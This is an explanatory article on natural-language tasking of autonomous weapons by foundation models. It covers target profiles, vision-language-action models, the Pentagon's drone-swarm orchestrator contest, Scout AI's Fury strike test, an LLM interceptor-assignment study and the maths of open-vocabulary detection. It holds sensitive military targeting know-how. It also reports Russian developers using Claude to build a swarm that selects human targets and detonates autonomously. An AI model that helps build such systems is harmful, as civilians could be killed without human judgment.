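# Foundation models and natural-language tasking of autonomous weapons

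## What does it mean to give a weapon its task in words?

Definitions vary in wording, but an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomy in weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have fielded some kind since the early 1980s. In the older systems, engineers set the kind of target before anyone uses the weapon, such as a radar frequency or the heat of an engine. With foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then apply to many tasks, the operator can instead say or type what should happen, and a model turns the words into actions by a drone or a ground vehicle. Trials since 2024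 have tested this on real vehicles, some of them armed.

Suppose an officer tells a group of armed drones, "Find the fuel trucks behind the ridge and stop them reaching the bridge before dark. Stay clear of the village." Soldiers given this fuel-truck order would fill in many details the words leave out, such as what counts as stopping a truck and how near the village is too near. A weapon needs the same gaps filled. They can be filled years ahead in a laboratory, minutes ahead at a console, or during the flight, and much of the argument over such weapons depends on when this happens.

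### Weapons that strike a "what"

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that carries a warhead, is one of the simplest cases. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it in *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) as a "fully autonomous" weapon that finds and destroys enemy radars. According to Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, the drone flies to its designated area and searches for radio frequencies that someone specified beforehand. If it finds a match, it can home in on the signal and destroy the source without immediate supervision. They list an endurance of nine hours and a range of 200 kilometres, so much can change between the launch and the strike.

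Brookings explains in *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* that a homing missile such as the HARM attacks the same air-defence sites as the Harpy, but a person directs the missile at a target, and it has only a short flight in which to find that target. The Harpy's operator chooses an area and a set of frequencies, so which radar the Harpy hits, and when, depends on who switches one on. Horowitz points out that even with an ordinary radar-homing missile, nothing checks after launch whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

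Those frequencies are the Harpy's target profile, the set of conditions in a weapon's sensor data that causes it to apply force. The term became established in the debate largely through Article 36, a British non-profit group, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Richard Moyes developed it in Article 36's *Target profiles*, a discussion paper of August 2019, but he did not coin it. Britain's delegation had spoken of limiting a machine's "target sets or profiles" in March 2019, at the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and the defence trade press had used the phrase as well. Article 36's earlier papers had called the same thing "proxy data".

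Moyes starts by distinguishing two ways of aiming. Guns, artillery and ordinary bombs apply force to a "where and when". A person picks the place and the moment because they believe the target is there. Landmines, missile defences and some torpedoes apply force to a "what". Within some bounded area and period, sensors collect data, a machine analyses the data, and the weapon applies force if they match a target profile, without anyone picking the exact place or moment.

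Moyes's plainest example is a mine whose whole target profile is a weight of more than 10 kilograms on its pressure plate. The designers had soldiers in mind, but children, many animals and practically every vehicle also match. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, but research at Loughborough University that Article 36 cites found that a skipping child could press down harder than that. The user therefore always has to distinguish the things they mean to hit from the things that match the profile. The two may nearly coincide for a system that recognises the acoustic signatures of individual warships, but they differ widely for the mine. Moyes writes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent", so a commander needs to know what else matches it.

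The ICRC took up the idea of a target profile in its May 2021 position. It said that autonomous weapons strike on the basis of a "generalized" target profile, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives as examples the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. By August 2026 the term had appeared in proposed treaty language. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to prohibit systems whose target profile represents a person.

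### What the models take in and put out

A language model takes in text and produces text. According to *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026), such models capture long-range dependencies in text, an ability a program needs to connect "them" in the fuel-truck order with the trucks rather than the ridge. The output can be prose, a numbered plan, computer code, or commands in whatever format an autopilot accepts. In *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, Krishnan and Ting (2026) propose but have not evaluated a design in which a model takes the operator's words, the drones the operator has selected and the state of the map, and returns a validated sequence of flight commands. A model that takes only text cannot see the scene, so it cannot tell which of five shapes on a track is the fuel truck.

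A vision-language model takes in images as well as text, and usually answers in text. Given a frame from a drone's camera and asked whether it shows a fuel truck, the model will answer, though it may be wrong. Developers train these models on internet-scale collections of captioned pictures. *VISOR* (2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the picture into numbers, a small connecting module converts those into a form the language model can take, and the language model produces the answer. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), by Sa, Park and colleagues, explains that such models are attractive for robotics because they recognise objects and spatial relations without any training on robots. Linking the words of an order to the right object, place or time is called grounding, and vision-language models do this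 for objects in view.

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(A | I, ℓ, q), where I is the images, ℓ is the instruction and q is the robot's readings of its own state, such as joint positions. The model π produces A, a short run of future actions, then takes in new images and produces the next run. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that expressed robot movements as text tokens, the fragments of words that language models handle, so it could generate movements the same way it generated text. *UAV-Track VLA* (2026), a civilian project, applies the approach to a drone that follows a target described in words. From the video and the description, the model estimates where the target is relative to the drone and outputs the next 25 moves, each a shift in three dimensions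 and a turn.

Builders can do all this with one network or stack several. In the stacked designs that Kadam and Parsa call hierarchical, an upper model produces output a person could read, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image, and a separate lower model carries it out. A single network doesn't have to produce anything readable between the camera and the motors. This matters for a weapon because a person or a program could check a readable step and reject it.

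### Three ways to set a task

An operator who wants to stop the fuel trucks can give a weapon that task in more than one way, and in some of them the weapon never receives most of the order.

The oldest way to give a weapon its task uses a fixed target class, a category of object that developers build into the weapon's software before use. Horowitz gives Schneider the example of an image classifier trained on Russian tanks. The weapon flies to an area, turns on its seeker, and checks images until it finds a Russian tank, which it destroys. An officer cannot give such a weapon the fuel-truck order. The nearest class in its software may be "military truck", or there may be no similar class. The officer has to translate the order by picking a class, drawing a search box behind the ridge that leaves out the village, and setting the search to end at dusk. The officer draws the box there because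 of the bridge, but the bridge is not in the weapon's instructions.

With a described target, the operator specifies the target or kind of target in words at the time of use. The operator can type "fuel trucks" even though no developer made a class for them. They still set the area and the time limit, but whether a water tanker or a flatbed carrying drums counts as a fuel truck depends on what the model associates with the phrase. Missiles and warships are military objects by nature, and the ICRC observes that present-day autonomous weapons typically attack only such objects. A fuel truck, however, may belong to an army or to a village filling station, and the two can look the same from above.

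A mission-level order states a result to achieve and leaves the choice of targets or means to the system. The officer's fuel-truck order, as spoken, is an example. "Stop them reaching the bridge" does not require destroying the trucks. A system might hit every truck, hit only the first one on a narrow track so that it blocks the others, crater the road, or destroy the bridge. The last two options use force against something the officer never named as a target. "Stay clear of the village" might likewise rule out flying over it, firing near it, or both.

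| | Fixed target class | Described target | Mission-level order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator decides | which entry in the library to use, where and for how long | the wording of the description, where and for how long | the result and any limits on how to reach it |
| The developer decides | the categories, the training images and how close a match must be | the model, its training data and how close a match must be, without knowing what operators will type | the model, the actions open to each vehicle and the points where a person must approve |
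| The model determines | whether an object belongs to the category | what the words cover and whether an object fits them | which objects matter, what to do about them and when the task is finished |

Real systems can mix these. Software may split a mission-level order into tasks and give one of them to a munition with a fixed target class, such as one that recognises only tanks. Software that turns one person's order into coordinated tasks for several uncrewed vehicles is called an orchestrator. Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes one by the American company Scout AI that issues instructions in each vehicle's own command format and leaves the flight controllers unmodified.

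Krishnan and Ting support using language to command drones, but they object that a free-prose mission brief "pushes the whole translation chain into one opaque model". They would have the operator select particular drones and give each selection a short instruction, with separate software for language, vision and placement. They argue that if one model handles everything and a drone gets "follow the red sedan" wrong, the operator cannot tell whether the model misparsed the sentence, lost the car or sent the drone to the wrong spot.

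### Programmer, adviser, interpreter

A language model can contribute to killing without ever processing a weapon's orders. An engineer might use one to write tracking software, which the team then tests and loads onto the weapon. The weapon flies with no language model aboard, and its software and target class are as fixed as if a person had written all the code.

The model might instead advise, sorting images and reports and recommending targets for a human to choose from. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* points out that the same type of recognition software can serve in such "decision support" or control a weapon directly, so the difference is in how the output is used. Some people worry more about the adviser. Horowitz mainly fears that senior leaders will trust a dashboard too much. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*,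 call on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules for them.

In the role discussed here, the model is an interpreter, turning a person's words into orders for a weapon during use. This role overlaps slightly with programming and advising. A model that writes code after the operator has spoken is interpreting, even though it produces software, because no tester saw the code beforehand. According to Flaherty, Scout AI's orchestrator drafts a mission plan and submits it for approval, then tasks each vehicle, monitors progress and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. The first step resembles advice, but the later ones are interpretation. Horowitz doubted in March 2026 that language models were ready for use inside autonomous weapons, and said the Pentagon was not putting them there. Horowitz added that an autonomous weapon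 generally has no data link, so a model that runs only in the cloud could not power one.

### Looser in which sense?

The central question is whether people specify goals more loosely for weapons given their tasks in words than for weapons with fixed target classes, and what the answer means for definitions and rules based on target profiles.

"Loosely" could mean that too many things match. In that sense, a description in words may well be less loose than a mine's trigger. "The fuel trucks behind the ridge" excludes every truck on the near side, and an operator could also specify the colour of the cab. The 10-kilogram mine, which has only a spring to sense its target, is far looser. But "loosely" could also mean that nobody can say in advance what will match, and in that sense words may be looser. Anyone can check the mine's condition with a set of weights, and the developer of a tank classifier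 can at least collect lookalikes and see which ones it mistakes for tanks. A developer whose customers may type anything has no comparable set of cases to test.

Sa and colleagues write that the instruction given to a vision-language-action model specifies its goal "implicitly". They define success as S(ℓ, o) = 1 if the final observation o satisfies the instruction ℓ, and 0 otherwise. This formula scores a finished task, whereas the condition w > 10 kg triggers an explosion. The difficulty in applying the formula is deciding whether the observation satisfies the instruction. In practice, they write, a human judge, another model or a set of written conditions decides this.

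Moyes acknowledged in 2019 that a system might one day construct its own target profiles instead of being given them, and thought a commander would find it hard to predict what such a system would do. Whether a weapon given its target in words is such a system depends on what counts as the profile. It could be the phrase "fuel trucks", which the operator wrote and can read. It could also be whatever the model matches to that phrase in a particular light and from a particular height. Nobody has written that down, and it is not yet clear whether a commander can learn enough from testing about what it includes.

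## What has been built and tested since 2024?

In January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million to build software that would let one person command a mixed fleet of drones in plain language. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes this software as an "orchestrator" that accepts voice, text or touch and works with machines of any make. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, launched the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

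DAWG is essentially a new name for Replicator, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. Replicator was a programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly, and it missed a delivery goal in August 2025. More drones are of limited use to a commander who must find a trained pilot for each one. The Navy had been testing groups of robots for over a decade, but its SWARM events put about a dozen boats through very simple manoeuvres, and the drones in its LOCUST events flew choreographed routines.

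Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs DAWG, wanted operators to use "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. The fuel-truck order fits that description closely, with an effect (the trucks don't reach the bridge), a constraint (the village) and a deadline (dark). So the Pentagon was asking for software that accepts mission-level orders, although the sample orders it gave companies were more modest.

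Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two orders. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" names the vehicles and a standard formation, which leaves almost nothing to interpret. The other order is for the craft to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further tasking "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Software can easily check whether something has crossed a line on a map, but it also needs a test for what counts as a threat. The order doesn't include that test or specify what the craft should do once a threat has crossed.

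### When the link fails

Jamming or a hill can cut the operator's connection. Under the contest guidance, the orchestrator must work with an intermittent connection and may eventually have to run on local hardware without cloud access. Running locally would address Horowitz's doubt about models that run only in the cloud. Breaking Defense expects the hard part to be building software that adapts its plan to new information without stopping to ask the human what to do.

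The guidance also requires a realistic display of the state of communications and of what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". An operator whose map still shows every drone might think they can call off a strike when the signal can no longer get through. An accurate display would correct that belief but would not restore control. The passages that Breaking Defense quotes do not specify whether a drone that has lost contact should circle, fly home or carry on to the target. That choice could easily arise halfway through the fuel-truck order, when two trucks are burning and a third is driving towards the village.

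Voice control would let soldiers under fire keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, but Breaking Defense calls it probably the project's biggest challenge because spoken interfaces lag behind typed ones. The company Primordial says it has already field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators, and it has shown the drones to reporters, including some from Breaking Defense.

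### Who entered, and who left

The companies had until 25 January to apply, and those selected had to be ready for testing within ten days of being notified. A company that failed one round, which the unit called a sprint, could not enter the next. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* lists five phases over six months, starting with software and moving to real-world tests. The later phases include finding and ultimately engaging targets, so this was a weapons project even if the early rounds involved only formations.

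Most of what the public knows about the entrants comes from people who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) names SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, though Singh, writing for Reuters, could not verify the report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* reports that OpenAI joined a team led by Applied Intuition. Defense Magazine's *SpaceX Enters the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Race for Voice-Controlled Drone Swarms* also connects OpenAI with Sierra Nevada Corporation and NODA AI.

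Two people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's spoken words into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting (*OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial*, 2026). SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project. The Decoder reports that several defence officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation because they worried about putting it into weapons platforms.

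How well the limit works depends on the order given. Turning "echelon left" into five sets of coordinates is ordinary translation, but "stop them reaching the bridge" requires a decision about whether the drones will hit the trucks or block the road. If the language model converts that order into digital instructions, it makes the decision, even though it has no formal authority over targets. The limit works much better if the model only fills in a form (area, vehicle type and deadline) and other software or a person chooses what to attack. It is unclear from the reports which arrangement the team used.

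Google's proposal was among those selected, but the company told the government on 11 February that it would not continue. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg (*Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

Anthropic also applied to the contest while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that Claude would translate spoken orders and coordinate the fleet, but would not select targets autonomously or make weapons decisions, and that people could monitor the system and shut it down. Coordination goes further than OpenAI's reported role, because software that assigns drones to locations also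 influences which drone finds a target. The Pentagon did not choose Anthropic. The Decoder reports that the contract went to SpaceX and xAI and to two companies partnered with OpenAI, but Bloomberg reported in February that they had only been selected to compete.

The contest's outcome is unclear. On 18 August, about when six months would have run out, Forisha (2026), in *NODA AI's Phil Duong On Building Mission Command For Autonomous Forces*, credited Duong's company with a $100 million award from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The sum, the subject and NODA AI's reported place in the contest suggest that this was the prize. But Forisha doesn't name the contest, and the Defense Innovation Unit had expected to make several awards from the $100 million, so this may be a separate contract. Even if it is the prize, no scores from the sprints accompany it to show how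 well the software interpreted orders.

### Scout AI blows up a truck

On 18 February 2026, Scout AI (2026), a Californian company founded two years earlier, released a video of its Fury orchestrator directing one ground vehicle and several drones. In the test, at a closed site in central California, a drone used an explosive charge to destroy an unarmed truck.

According to the company's release and TechSpot's account, which draws on reporting by Wired, the sequence began when someone entered a command. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) drew up a plan and, after the commander approved it, gave each vehicle its task in natural language. Models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones turned those tasks into commands for their driving and flight software. The ground vehicle drove to a waypoint and released the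 drones. When one drone identified the target vehicle, the large model redirected the others. One drone then received what TechSpot calls "computational clearance" and detonated on impact. Finally, the system assessed the damage.

Natural language was therefore the interface both between the commander and the large model and between the large model and the smaller ones. The commander approved a plan, but each vehicle's model worked from a sentence that the large model wrote from that plan and rewrote when circumstances changed. If the plan says "destroy the truck at the fork" and the drone is told to "destroy the truck on the road", the commander has approved something slightly different from the drone's instruction. A log of these internal messages would make such discrepancies easy to find afterwards, but finding them during the attack would be harder because the strike followed within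 minutes.

Neither the release nor TechSpot prints the wording of the order. If the order described the target by giving the truck's appearance and location, the test mainly shows that the models can find a vehicle and coordinate an approach. If it was something like "stop traffic on this road", the system had to choose the target itself. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives "find the red vehicle" as an example of what a commander could say, not as the order used in the test.

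Scout AI describes approval before execution and a human "in the loop for supervision", while TechSpot writes that the system completed the strike without real-time human intervention. Both accounts can be true if a person approved the plan and then watched without intervening. They don't establish whether anyone separately confirmed the truck after the drone found it, or whether the person watching had a working way to stop the drone.

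The test shows that the chain from a command to an explosion can work on real vehicles. Scout AI says it used no script, computer-generated imagery or manual operation. The published accounts don't give the number of attempts or mention any other vehicles that the drone had to leave alone. If the truck was the only vehicle in the area, a drone that attacked the first vehicle it saw would have produced the same video. The test also didn't include an enemy who jams signals or hides trucks.

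Supporters still have a reasonable argument for building such systems. Older autonomous software follows branches that engineers wrote in advance, and can get stuck when something unforeseen happens. According to New Atlas, which relies on the company's material, Fury could send other drones to scout if the first could not see the red vehicle. It can also read the technical documentation of an unfamiliar machine and work out how to command it, which would spare engineers from writing new software for every type of drone. Collin Otis, the company's technology chief, said the system operates within defined rules of engagement. Horowitz thinks the United States has to develop military AI to stay competitive, but told Wired that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at shopping online. Colby Adcock, the chief executive, estimated that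 Fury needed at least another year of development before deployment.

### Ten interceptors, ten targets

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), Autenrieb and Ostermann at the German Aerospace Center had a language model choose which interceptor should go after which incoming target. Their simulation contains three defended sites, ten attackers and ten interceptors already in the air.

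Engineers normally treat this as an optimisation problem. Let z_ik be 1 if interceptor i goes to target k, and 0 otherwise. Each interceptor gets exactly one target, and the software looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost, Σ c_ik z_ik. A typical cost for one pairing is

c_ik = w_d‖r_ik‖ + w_v‖v_ik‖ + w_θθ_k + w_ψψ_k

where r_ik is the relative position, v_ik the relative velocity, θ_k the threat that the target poses and ψ_k its importance in context, such as how close it is to a defended site. The four weights w express how much each consideration matters. Somebody has to pick them, and Autenrieb and Ostermann complain that weights which suit one scenario often suit another badly. Once someone has chosen them, the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment exactly.

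Their alternative gives the same measurements to OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and replaces the weights with written instructions to prefer "small distance, high closing speed, and low time-to-asset", put high-priority sites first, and keep the previous assignment unless a change is "clearly advantageous". The model returns ten numbers, one target for each interceptor. An ordinary guidance law then steers the interceptors until the next round. Each answer took one to two seconds. After 290 seconds of simulated time, the interceptors had stopped all ten attackers before any reached a protected zone. The classical algorithms did about equally well.

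This result is weaker than it sounds, because the attackers flew without evading and the model had complete information about them. In the paper's procedure, the Hungarian algorithm supplies the first assignment. A model that then copied the previous assignment every time might also have protected all three sites, since the prompt told it to avoid changes and the attackers did nothing that required any. The paper reports that the model kept its assignments consistent throughout, which could mean either that it worked out each one or that it copied the last. A harder test would start from a bad assignment, or have attackers turn towards a different site halfway.

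Autenrieb and Ostermann also say the model is easier to interpret than the classical methods, but their sample answer casts doubt on this. According to its explanation, interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, yet the row of numbers is identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. They label the answer a potential response, so it may be a mock-up. Even so, a commander who read only the explanation would wrongly believe that the two interceptors had been reassigned.

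The software around the model catches some errors. If the answer is malformed, the program queries the model again, and after repeated failures it switches to a classical algorithm. It also changes any target number outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one, so an answer that sent an interceptor to a nonexistent target 11 would presumably become a correctly formatted order to attack target 10, even though nobody chose that target.

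No commander gave the model instructions during this experiment. Engineers wrote the goal beforehand, and the model received the targets as numbered rows in a table. The experiment is still a clear example of stating a goal in words instead of numbers. An engineer can look up how w_d compares with w_θ, but has to run the model many times to learn what it treats as "clearly advantageous".

The US Army had tried a broader planning task in 2024. In *COA-GPT*, Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the Army's research laboratory gave a language model a written mission and information about terrain and forces. Within seconds, it proposed several courses of action, the military term for alternative plans. A commander could comment on a plan in ordinary language, get a revised version and choose which plan to use. The researchers then simulated the plans in a version of the video game StarCraft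 II adapted to a military scenario. Once a person accepted a plan, it went straight into execution, an arrangement similar to the one Fury later used with real vehicles.

Chinese work is harder to assess from outside. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's AI models. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. Norinco was launching a product and the university's system is a planning aid, so neither is evidence of a weapon that carries out natural-language orders.

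### Swarms that take no spoken orders

Other recent drones have a good deal of autonomy but no language model to interpret orders. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, describes a demonstration in Maryland by the drone software company Auterion. Five small quadcopters attacked a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator zoomed in on the lead drone's video, marked five groups of pixels on the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed a button. Each drone locked on to one group and flew the last 200 metres on its own. They hit the side of the tank one after another with chalk charges, and would have followed it if it had moved.

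The operator there touched one particular tank on a picture to select it, and even chose which part to attack, without describing a target or choosing a target class. The software had to track the marked pixels and fly the drones. When the operator can already see the target, few methods are more precise, and an order in words would only add a chance of misunderstanding. The method doesn't help with targets the operator can't yet see, such as trucks behind a ridge.

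Auterion had earlier used live explosives. On 8 January 2026, in the first experiment of a Pentagon programme called Swarm Forge, one lead drone and three attack drones struck three inflatable tanks at a National Guard base in Florida. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. The footage, which lasts less than a minute and a half, doesn't show whether the system was a guided weapon or one that selects its own targets.

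A Swarm Forge trial in June was more demanding, because the drones had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of them proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and human commanders refused. A defence official suspected that the drones had reverted to earlier training, in which they learned to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. If the official is right, the fault came from the software's training, and a more carefully worded order wouldn't have fixed it. InternetUA doesn't name the companies involved.

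A fair comparison with weapons tasked in words would set the errors of language models against those of real classifiers, which can mistake a civilian pickup for a military one. The June trial also shows why it matters where in the process a human check takes place. People decided whether to act on the drones' proposals, so two mistakes (wrong kind of vehicle, wrong place) led only to a note for the developers.

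In Sweden, a drone went further by selecting its own target and bombing it. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by a person. The limits a map sets on a weapon are easy to inspect. A line around a village is more precise than the instruction "stay clear of the village," which could mean several distances, but the line works only if the drone knows its own position.

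In the last case, a language model served as a programmer. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* summarises a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026. A small team of developers in Russia used Claude to build software for a drone swarm called DronDoc or Serafim. The software handled coordination, computer vision and guidance in the final approach, and let drones select targets, including people, and issue the command to detonate without a human. The team trained the vision system on Ukrainian combat footage and loaded the software on to real development boards for testing. It is unclear whether they flew it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but any software the team had already saved would keep working without Claude.

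### In trials, in combat and on paper

| Case | What people decided | What software decided | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fury, shown February 2026 | The order and approval of the plan | Each vehicle's task, the search and the final approach | Live explosive, test site |
| German interceptor study, November 2025 | The goal and preferences, written into the prompt | Which interceptor took which target | Simulation |
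| COA-GPT, 2024 | The mission, comments and choice of plan | The content of the plans | Adapted video game |
| Auterion on the farm, reported August 2026 | Five points on one tank | Flight and tracking | Chalk charges, real tank |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | Whether to accept each target | Which vehicles to propose | Field trial |
| Swedish drone, reported September 2026 | The map | Which target to strike | Live drone strike |
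| DronDoc or Serafim, reported September 2026 | The design, with Claude's help | Targets and detonation, as designed | Test boards; flights unknown |

Combat experience comes from drones whose operators did not give them orders in natural language. Lorenz Meier, who runs Auterion, says that drones with its technology have carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps identify the target. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces told Manson that they could not comment. These drones operated individually, but Ukraine has also used swarms in combat. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Soldiers set the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes.

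The contest's final phases were to include engagement, which would have brought natural-language orders closest to this kind of use. There is no public information on whether any entrant reached those phases. Swarm Forge continued separately, with a third round due in September 2026, and an official running it said that no single company could yet do everything the Pentagon needed. Radio links were difficult to set up, and combat drones still had trouble carrying enough computing power for AI. Limited computing power is especially a problem for a system like Fury, which put 10-billion-parameter models on its vehicles and used a model at least ten times larger for planning.

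## How does a machine find a target it knows only from a description?

Looking for a fuel truck takes a much smaller model than planning an attack on one. The usual method is open-vocabulary detection, which finds objects in an image from a text description instead of a fixed list of categories. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) compares five such detectors. The smallest has 26 million parameters and processes about 65 images a second. The largest has 435 million parameters and processes about three images a second. Even the largest is less than a twentieth of the size of the models on Fury's vehicles.

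### From a phrase to a box

The method grew out of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for pictures and another for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers that defines a direction. Training adjusts the networks until the vector for a photo of a truck points in nearly the same direction as the vector for the words "a truck".

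After that, nobody has to train a new category in order to search for it. The software encodes the operator's phrase and compares directions. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, write the comparison as a cosine:

s(I, t) = f(I) · g(t) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(t)‖)

Here f(I) is the vector for the image I, and g(t) is the vector for the text t. Dividing by the lengths of the two vectors makes the score depend only on the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Even a good match in CLIP often scores only about 0.3.

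CLIP scores a whole picture, whereas a detector scores parts of it. *Grounding DINO* (2023), which later researchers often use for comparison, mixes the text with the image at several stages, so the phrase affects which regions the detector proposes as well as how it scores them. Each proposal has a box and a score. Somebody has to choose a score threshold. The software discards proposals below it, removes duplicate boxes around the same object, and reports the rest. In a search for trucks, a lower threshold finds more of them but also reports more things that aren't trucks.

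YOLO-World, one of the fast detectors in Tsourveloudis's comparison, can encode its search phrases ahead of time and merge the encodings into the network. A drone could then fly without the text encoder, but it couldn't search for a new phrase until someone had encoded it.

### Why the other phrases matter

If the software has several phrases to choose from, it can turn their similarities into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

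p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The number τ, called the temperature, sets how sharply a small difference in similarity becomes a large difference in probability.

Suppose a drone behind the ridge photographs a tanker lorry. The similarity is 0.28 for "fuel truck", 0.26 for "water tanker" and 0.22 for "bus". With τ at 0.01, the software multiplies each of these by 100 before applying the softmax, and gets about 88% for the fuel truck, 12% for the water tanker and 0.2% for the bus. If the operator has asked for alerts only above 90%, the software doesn't send one.

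Suppose someone deletes "water tanker" from the list. The photograph's similarity to "fuel truck" is still 0.28, but "fuel truck" now scores 99.8% and the operator gets an alert. Softmax divides 100% among the phrases on the list, so the score only means that the lorry looks more like a fuel truck than like a bus. Because the formula uses only the difference between similarities, even a barn that looks little like either, with a similarity of 0.12 to "fuel truck" and 0.08 to "bus", would score 98% as a fuel truck.

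Some newer detectors score each phrase separately. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that first estimates how likely the picture is to contain a match for the phrase. For each region, it then estimates how likely that region is to be a match, assuming the picture contains one, and multiplies the two numbers. If the picture scores 0.6 and the region scores 0.9, the result is 0.54, just above the 0.5 cut-off used in testing. Deleting the phrase "water tanker" would not change the score for "fuel truck", though a water tanker that looks like a fuel truck could still score above the cut-off.

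Training on near misses helps with lookalikes. Carion and colleagues showed the model pictures along with plausible phrases that did not apply to them. With 30 such phrases per picture, the model's score for judging whether something was present rose from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a weapon, someone would have to think of the near misses in advance and gather pictures of them.

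### Five fuel trucks among 200 vehicles

A detector with good test scores can still be wrong most of the time it reports a target. Suppose its maker truthfully advertises that it finds 90% of fuel trucks and wrongly flags 3% of other vehicles. In an area with 200 vehicles, five of them fuel trucks, it will flag on average 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 fuel trucks and 0.03 × 195 ≈ 5.9 other vehicles. A flagged vehicle therefore has only about a 43% chance of being a fuel truck.

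Raising the threshold helps somewhat. If it cuts the detection rate to 70% and the false alarm rate to 1%, the drone on average flags 3.5 fuel trucks, misses 1.5, and flags about two other vehicles. Searching a smaller area can help more. If the officer draws a box behind the ridge that contains the five fuel trucks and only 15 other vehicles, the detector at its original threshold flags an average of 4.5 fuel trucks and 0.45 others, so about 91% of its reports are right. Accuracy improves because the officer has used other knowledge to exclude most of the vehicles the detector could get wrong.

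### Street photos, aerial images and infrared

These detectors work well on ordinary photographs. The usual score is average precision (AP), which combines the share of objects a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. A detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true one closely enough. SAM 3 reaches an AP of 56.4 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday pictures, and the larger version of *VL-DINO* (2026) reaches 50.0, both without training on COCO.

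VL-DINO detects rare objects about as well as it detects objects overall on LVIS, an image collection with many uncommon categories. It scores 41.8 on the rare categories and 40.2 overall, using a variant of average precision (AP). But "rare" in LVIS means seldom seen in everyday photos, so these scores don't measure how well a detector would handle an unfamiliar army vehicle under a camouflage net. People also still do better than machines across a wide vocabulary. On Meta's own benchmark of unusual phrases, SAM 3 scores 54.1, compared with an estimated 72.8 for humans.

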